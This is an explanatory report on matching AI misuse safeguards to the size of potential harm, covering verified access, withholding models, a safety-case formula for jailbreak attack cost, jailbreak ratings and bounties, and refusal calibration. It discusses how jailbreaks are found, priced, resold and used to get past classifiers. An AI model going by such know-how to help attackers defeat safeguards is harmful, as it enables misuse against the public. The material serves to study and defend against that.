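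In biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that vetted developers and US government partners would get wider access to GPT-Rosalind for work such as pandemic preparedness. Vetting may be more manageable in biology than in computer security because fewer people need help with dangerous work. But it can confirm that someone is a biologist without showing what they intend to do, and one bad decision could do far more harm than in most cyber cases.

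Governments have also begun to control who can use some AI models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted a new model at the US administration's request in June, while Anthropic received permission for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. A government may know more than an AI company about who is dangerous, but it may also prefer some customers for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company abroad has little chance to object.

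### Keeping a model back

Jailbreakers can't attack a model that the public can't use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public. It gave access to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could prepare their defences (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). A version with added safeguards reached the public about two months later.

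Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had a stronger model, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

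That condition ties release to the quality of the safeguards, so a more dangerous model should have to wait for better ones. If Anthropic keeps to it, an outsider would have to steal the weights, corrupt an employee or take over a trusted partner's account, all much harder than a jailbreak. Those attacks remain possible while the model is withheld, because a model in daily use by staff still has weights to steal and users to target. Axios found that Anthropic was using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work.

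Withholding a model is also the least selective of these measures. A classifier can block questions about nerve agents and still allow questions about cancer drugs. Withholding the model denies the whole improvement to everyone outside the company and its partners, including the many people whose work has nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

How long the protection lasts depends on what other developers release. Open models have recently trailed the leading models in cybersecurity by six or seven months, so a company that holds back alone can delay a capable attacker by about that long, or less if a rival releases a similar model sooner. Amodei believes that careful practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who value them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reaching very low risk would require many years of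 slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. Lifland is mainly concerned with controlling superintelligent AI, which may take that long, but even a few months can help defenders against misuse.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Getting past a phone-number check costs a scammer and a would-be poisoner the same few dollars. That may deter someone who hopes to make $40, but it hardly matters to a group with $100,000 to spend. To make attacks cost more where the harm is greater, a developer needs a safeguard it can strengthen for one subject or group of users without changing it for others.

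| Measure | What a developer can turn up as harm rises | What adds the same cost whatever the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Strictness in each subject | Basic screening of all traffic |
| Layers | Extra filters of a different kind for the worst subjects | A second filter with the same blind spots |
| Price per attempt | Closer monitoring and costlier identities | The query fee and an ordinary account |
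| Discovery and repair | Bounties and testing hours by subject | Patching prompts that are already public |
| Verified access | Evidence, background checks and limits on users | One identity check for every customer |
| Withheld release | How safe the filters must be before release | A delay of the same length for every model |

Fixed costs are still useful. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard would give every leading model a minimum level of protection, and small frauds are common enough that adding a few dollars to each attempt could prevent many of them. Detection does more against large harms, because the cost it imposes on attackers multiplies with the number of attempts. A profit-seeking attacker is also deterred sooner when each unit of search costs more.

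Five of these six measures work only if the developer runs the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up those five and is left with steps taken beforehand, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The sixth, withholding release, doesn't depend on running the model, since a developer can always decline to publish.

For hosted models, the best safeguard for a subject depends on how many honest people work in it and how easily a developer can identify them. A strict filter suits nerve agents because hardly anyone needs detailed help with them. In cybersecurity, the same filter would obstruct a whole profession, so verified access is better despite the paperwork and the new targets it creates for attackers. Withholding a model denies it to everyone, so it makes sense only when neither filters nor verified access work well enough.

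## How much attack cost a given harm calls for

A developer that can make its safeguards harder to break on one subject than on another still has to decide how much harder. Five hours of expert work might be plenty for a safeguard against phishing emails but far too little for one against a pandemic. To decide, the developer has to estimate harm from the measured attack cost.

### From hours of searching to expected harm

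*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way of doing this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and must show that the assistant adds less than a set amount to the harm expected each year.

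The developer first pays red-teamers to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and records how many answers each person gets and how many hours they spend. Actual bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds the time a novice would need to replace the account. For example, if replacing an account takes 20 hours and a red-teamer would have been banned five times during a seven-hour search for a jailbreak (invented figures), the developer records 107 hours.

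Experts then estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they would keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success would do. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how the attackers' time budgets are spread, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change p. Someone who works on a weapon for time t and spends a further E getting past the safeguards has the same chance as someone who works for t with an unguarded model:

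p with safeguards (t + E) = p without safeguards (t).

Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant.

In an example with invented figures, there are 60 would-be attackers a year, of whom 50 would spend 200 hours each and 10 would spend 1,000. Each hour with an unguarded model adds 0.001 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each hour without AI adds a quarter as much, and a success does $1 billion of damage. Attackers use the model only if it improves their chances, a choice Clymer and colleagues' formula leaves out.

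| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Harm from the 50 | Harm from the 10 | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| 7 hours | $96.5 million | $99.3 million | $146 million |
| 200 hours | $25 million | $80 million | $55 million |
| 750 hours | $25 million | $25 million | $0 |

Experts needed seven hours to break the safeguards of the better-defended model in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, about 40 times as long as for the older model. In this example, a safeguard that takes seven hours to break removes less than 3% of the added harm, because even the less determined attackers have 200 hours. The real effect could be much larger, since a novice would need longer than an expert and would lose time to bans. Still, making a safeguard take 40 times as long to break may reduce risk by far less than a factor of 40.

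Suppose the developer will accept $15 million of added harm a year. The safeguards must then take 600 hours to defeat. If a successful attack did $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, the required time would rise by less than a quarter, to 735 hours, because nobody in the example has more than 1,000 hours to spend. Clymer and colleagues set a similar limit by considering only novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

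The attack cost can also fall sharply after release, when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps its red team searching and gives itself a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a jailbreak appeared, because novices still had months of work to do. The one-month deadline is arbitrary and would be far too long for an attack that needs only a few answers and a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave unsolved.

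### When a few attackers have large budgets

The required cost behaves very differently if there is no upper limit on what attackers can spend. Suppose that the number of attackers able to spend at least c is

N(c) = k / c^α,

where k is a constant and α describes how quickly the number falls as the sum rises. If everyone who can afford to defeat a safeguard has the same chance of going on to do harm H, the expected harm is proportional to H / c^α. To keep it constant as H grows, the developer must raise c in proportion to

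H^(1/α).

The table shows what this means if 1,000 people can spend at least $1,000. These numbers are also invented.

| α | People able to spend at least $10,000 | Rise in attack cost needed for 10 times the harm | Rise needed for 100 times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | 100 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 10 | About 3 times | 10 times |

If a safeguard that costs $10,000 to defeat is good enough for one harm, a harm ten times as large requires a safeguard that costs $1 million, $100,000 or about $32,000 to defeat, depending on α. The $100,000 figure applies when α is 1, because the required cost then grows in proportion to the harm. The required cost also grows proportionally for Budish's blockchains, but there it depends on the size of the attacker's prize.

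The calculation assumes that as many people want to cause the larger harm as the smaller one. If a tenth as many people wanted to carry out an attack ten times as harmful, the required cost wouldn't change. The calculation also assumes that attackers have no cheaper route, such as an open model.

Nobody has measured α. To do so, researchers would need to know the budgets of many would-be attackers, including those who gave up, but the known cases mostly show what people spent rather than what they could have spent.

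There are also very few cases to learn from for the gravest harms. The standard error of an estimate of α from n budgets is about α/√n. With ten known budgets and an estimate of 1, the plausible range is roughly 0.4 to 1.6. If the harm were ten times greater, the attack cost would then need to be anywhere from about 4 to about 300 times higher.

A single value of α may not fit all attackers. Lone individuals, gangs and states get their money in different ways, and in RAND's classification of attackers, the largest state operation has a thousand times the budget of a crime syndicate. A curve that fits individuals well could be useless for predicting how many attackers have $10 million.

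### Capability thresholds

Most company schemes for tying protection to severity don't name a required attack cost. They use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a company promises extra scrutiny or stronger safeguards. In the process that the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes, a company identifies a risk, sets a threshold, tests whether its model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Every Forum member has published such a framework covering advanced cyber threats, though the Forum acknowledges that setting the thresholds and developing the safeguards can be difficult.

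A threshold determines when protection has to improve, but usually not how much an attack must cost afterwards. Even the thresholds can be vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

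Commitments on weight theft come closest to setting a required attack cost when they use RAND's security levels, since each level corresponds to an attacker with a certain budget. There is no equivalent for jailbreaks, though buyers of safes can get a similar rating. A safe rated TL-30 has withstood testers with specified tools for 30 minutes.

### Ratings for jailbreaks

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks after they have been found. Ferreira likens it to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, which draws lessons from two decades of CVSS, explains that such scores are meant to help an organisation decide what to deal with first.

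Anthropic designed its own draft scale, from 0 to 4, so that each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise a score, for example if the weakness will take a long time to repair, but they can't lower it. A high score is a reason to respond quickly, but it doesn't establish how expensive the jailbreak should have been to find. A regulator could turn the ratings into a requirement by adding a minimum cost, such as a rule that no level 4 jailbreak may cost less than $100,000 to find. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's system is known to include one.

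A shared scale would still help governments treat similar cases alike. Kahn (2026) reports in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* that the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared at least as severe as those that led to export controls on Claude Fable 5. CNAS wants the US government to grade each jailbreak by how many subjects it works on, whether it works over long tasks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can use it. Depending on the grade, the response would range from a patch to identity checks to withdrawing the model. This proposal links severity to the response after a safeguard fails, but doesn't specify how hard it should have been to make the safeguard fail.

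### Bounties as a price floor

A bounty puts a price on a jailbreak. According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Paying more for more severe findings ranks problems, as a rating does, and also draws more people to search for the worst ones.

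Clymer and colleagues go further, suggesting that a developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. This would set a minimum price based on attackers' budgets. Someone who finds a jailbreak and can collect $35,000 for it, the top bounty in one of Anthropic's programmes, has little reason to sell it to a single novice with less than $30,000.

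The minimum price set by a bounty is easy to get around, though. The finder could sell the same jailbreak to ten people for $5,000 each and make $50,000, or sell it to criminals first and claim the bounty later. An attacker who finds a jailbreak himself doesn't pay the market price. Gleave also reports that companies dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. If a finder expects an even chance of being paid, a $35,000 bounty is worth $17,500 to him. A bounty therefore works best as a minimum price when the company pays reliably and fixes the weakness quickly enough to spoil later sales.

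### Whether refusals match the risk

A developer could also use refusal training to match protection to the harm of each request. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models match their refusals to harm in this way. It defines expected harm as the severity of an act multiplied by the chance that the user can carry it out after getting the model's answer. That chance falls as the "execution cost" rises, meaning the money, skill, equipment and time the user still needs. A language model graded the requests for severity and execution cost, and people checked the execution-cost grades.

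Chen and colleagues argue that a model should be most careful with severe acts that are easy to carry out, because those are more likely to happen. Refusals rose with severity. Among the requests that were easiest to carry out, one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models answered 86.5% of the least severe and 34.4% of those at level 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. But the model was less careful with level 3 requests that were easy to carry out than with hard ones, and it answered none of the hardest.

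Most of the harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations were of the easy kind. Their execution costs averaged 1.35 in one collection and 1.13 in the other, while the averages in four standard safety tests were about one and a half times as high. A developer that trains its model to pass those tests may therefore neglect the most common misuse.

Refusing easy requests less often can be reasonable, because instructions that are easy to follow may also be easy to find elsewhere, and then a refusal prevents little harm. Chen and colleagues' formula has no term for this, whereas Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. Anthropic reasons similarly about Fable 5. It designed the model's classifiers to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. Anthropic is less concerned about flaws that other tools can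 detect, though it also blocks many of those searches as a safety margin.

The experiments also used open models without outside filters. Easy and hard requests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so a model that refuses anything nuclear will look as if it is responding to how hard a request is to carry out. In a small Llama model, the internal signal associated with refusal was weakest for requests of middling difficulty, not the easiest ones. So there is reasonable evidence that training makes models respond to severity, but it is less clear that ease of execution weakens their refusals.

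### The objection that the numbers are too exact

A target such as $100,000 looks far more precise than anyone's knowledge of attackers. Suppose estimates of the number of attackers, their time, their chance of success and the harm could each easily be three times too high or too low. The estimate of expected harm could then easily be wrong by a factor of nine if the errors are independent, and would be wrong by a factor of 81 if all four estimates were off by a factor of three in the direction that raises it, or all in the direction that lowers it.

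Measured attack costs are unstable too. FAR.AI's median cost for Grok 4.5 varied almost eightfold depending on how the imagined attacker searched. A developer could meet a target one month and miss it the next, without changing its safeguards, because somebody had invented a better search method. A developer that met the target might also stop looking for weaknesses that the agreed test doesn't cover.

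Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but argue that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all". They say cautious assumptions can make up for some of the uncertainty, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

The reply is persuasive because a developer makes this choice even if it doesn't name a figure. If it releases a model that costs $10,000 to jailbreak, it has decided that $10,000 is enough. An unstated target is no more accurate than a stated one, and it is much harder for outsiders to challenge. The risk model is more reliable for comparing two safeguards in the same subject than for judging whether the total risk is acceptable, because a mistake about the number of attackers or the damage affects both safeguards equally.

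A developer could avoid much of the false precision by naming a type of attacker and a rough budget. For example, it could aim to stop a novice with $30,000 and six months, and retest whenever search methods improve. Stating the target this way would make clear that it doesn't cover a gang with $1 million.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Even a developer that knew the right attack cost might not pay for safeguards that achieve it. In the example with 60 attackers, safeguards that take 200 hours to defeat reduce the expected harm by $95 million a year. Suppose they cost the developer $20 million a year in computing and lost customers. The safeguards are well worth having overall, but a developer that bears only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, would save just $9.5 million a year and lose money by installing them. It would have to bear just over 21% of the harm to break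 even.

Making companies liable for misuse would increase their share of the losses, but a company can't pay out more than it has. One worth $50 billion could cover at most 5% of a disaster that cost $1 trillion. Liability therefore gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the largest harms, which is a good argument for requiring protection in advance.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves how much protection is enough, too often with their own profits in mind. Under the proposal, government agencies would set hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear sites and biology laboratories, and each level would require its own safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and any company that hid known risks would face penalties.

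This would legally require stronger protection against greater harms, but it would specify safeguards instead of an attack cost. An examiner can easily check that a company has installed two classifiers, but somebody would have to attack them to find out whether they miss the same attacks.
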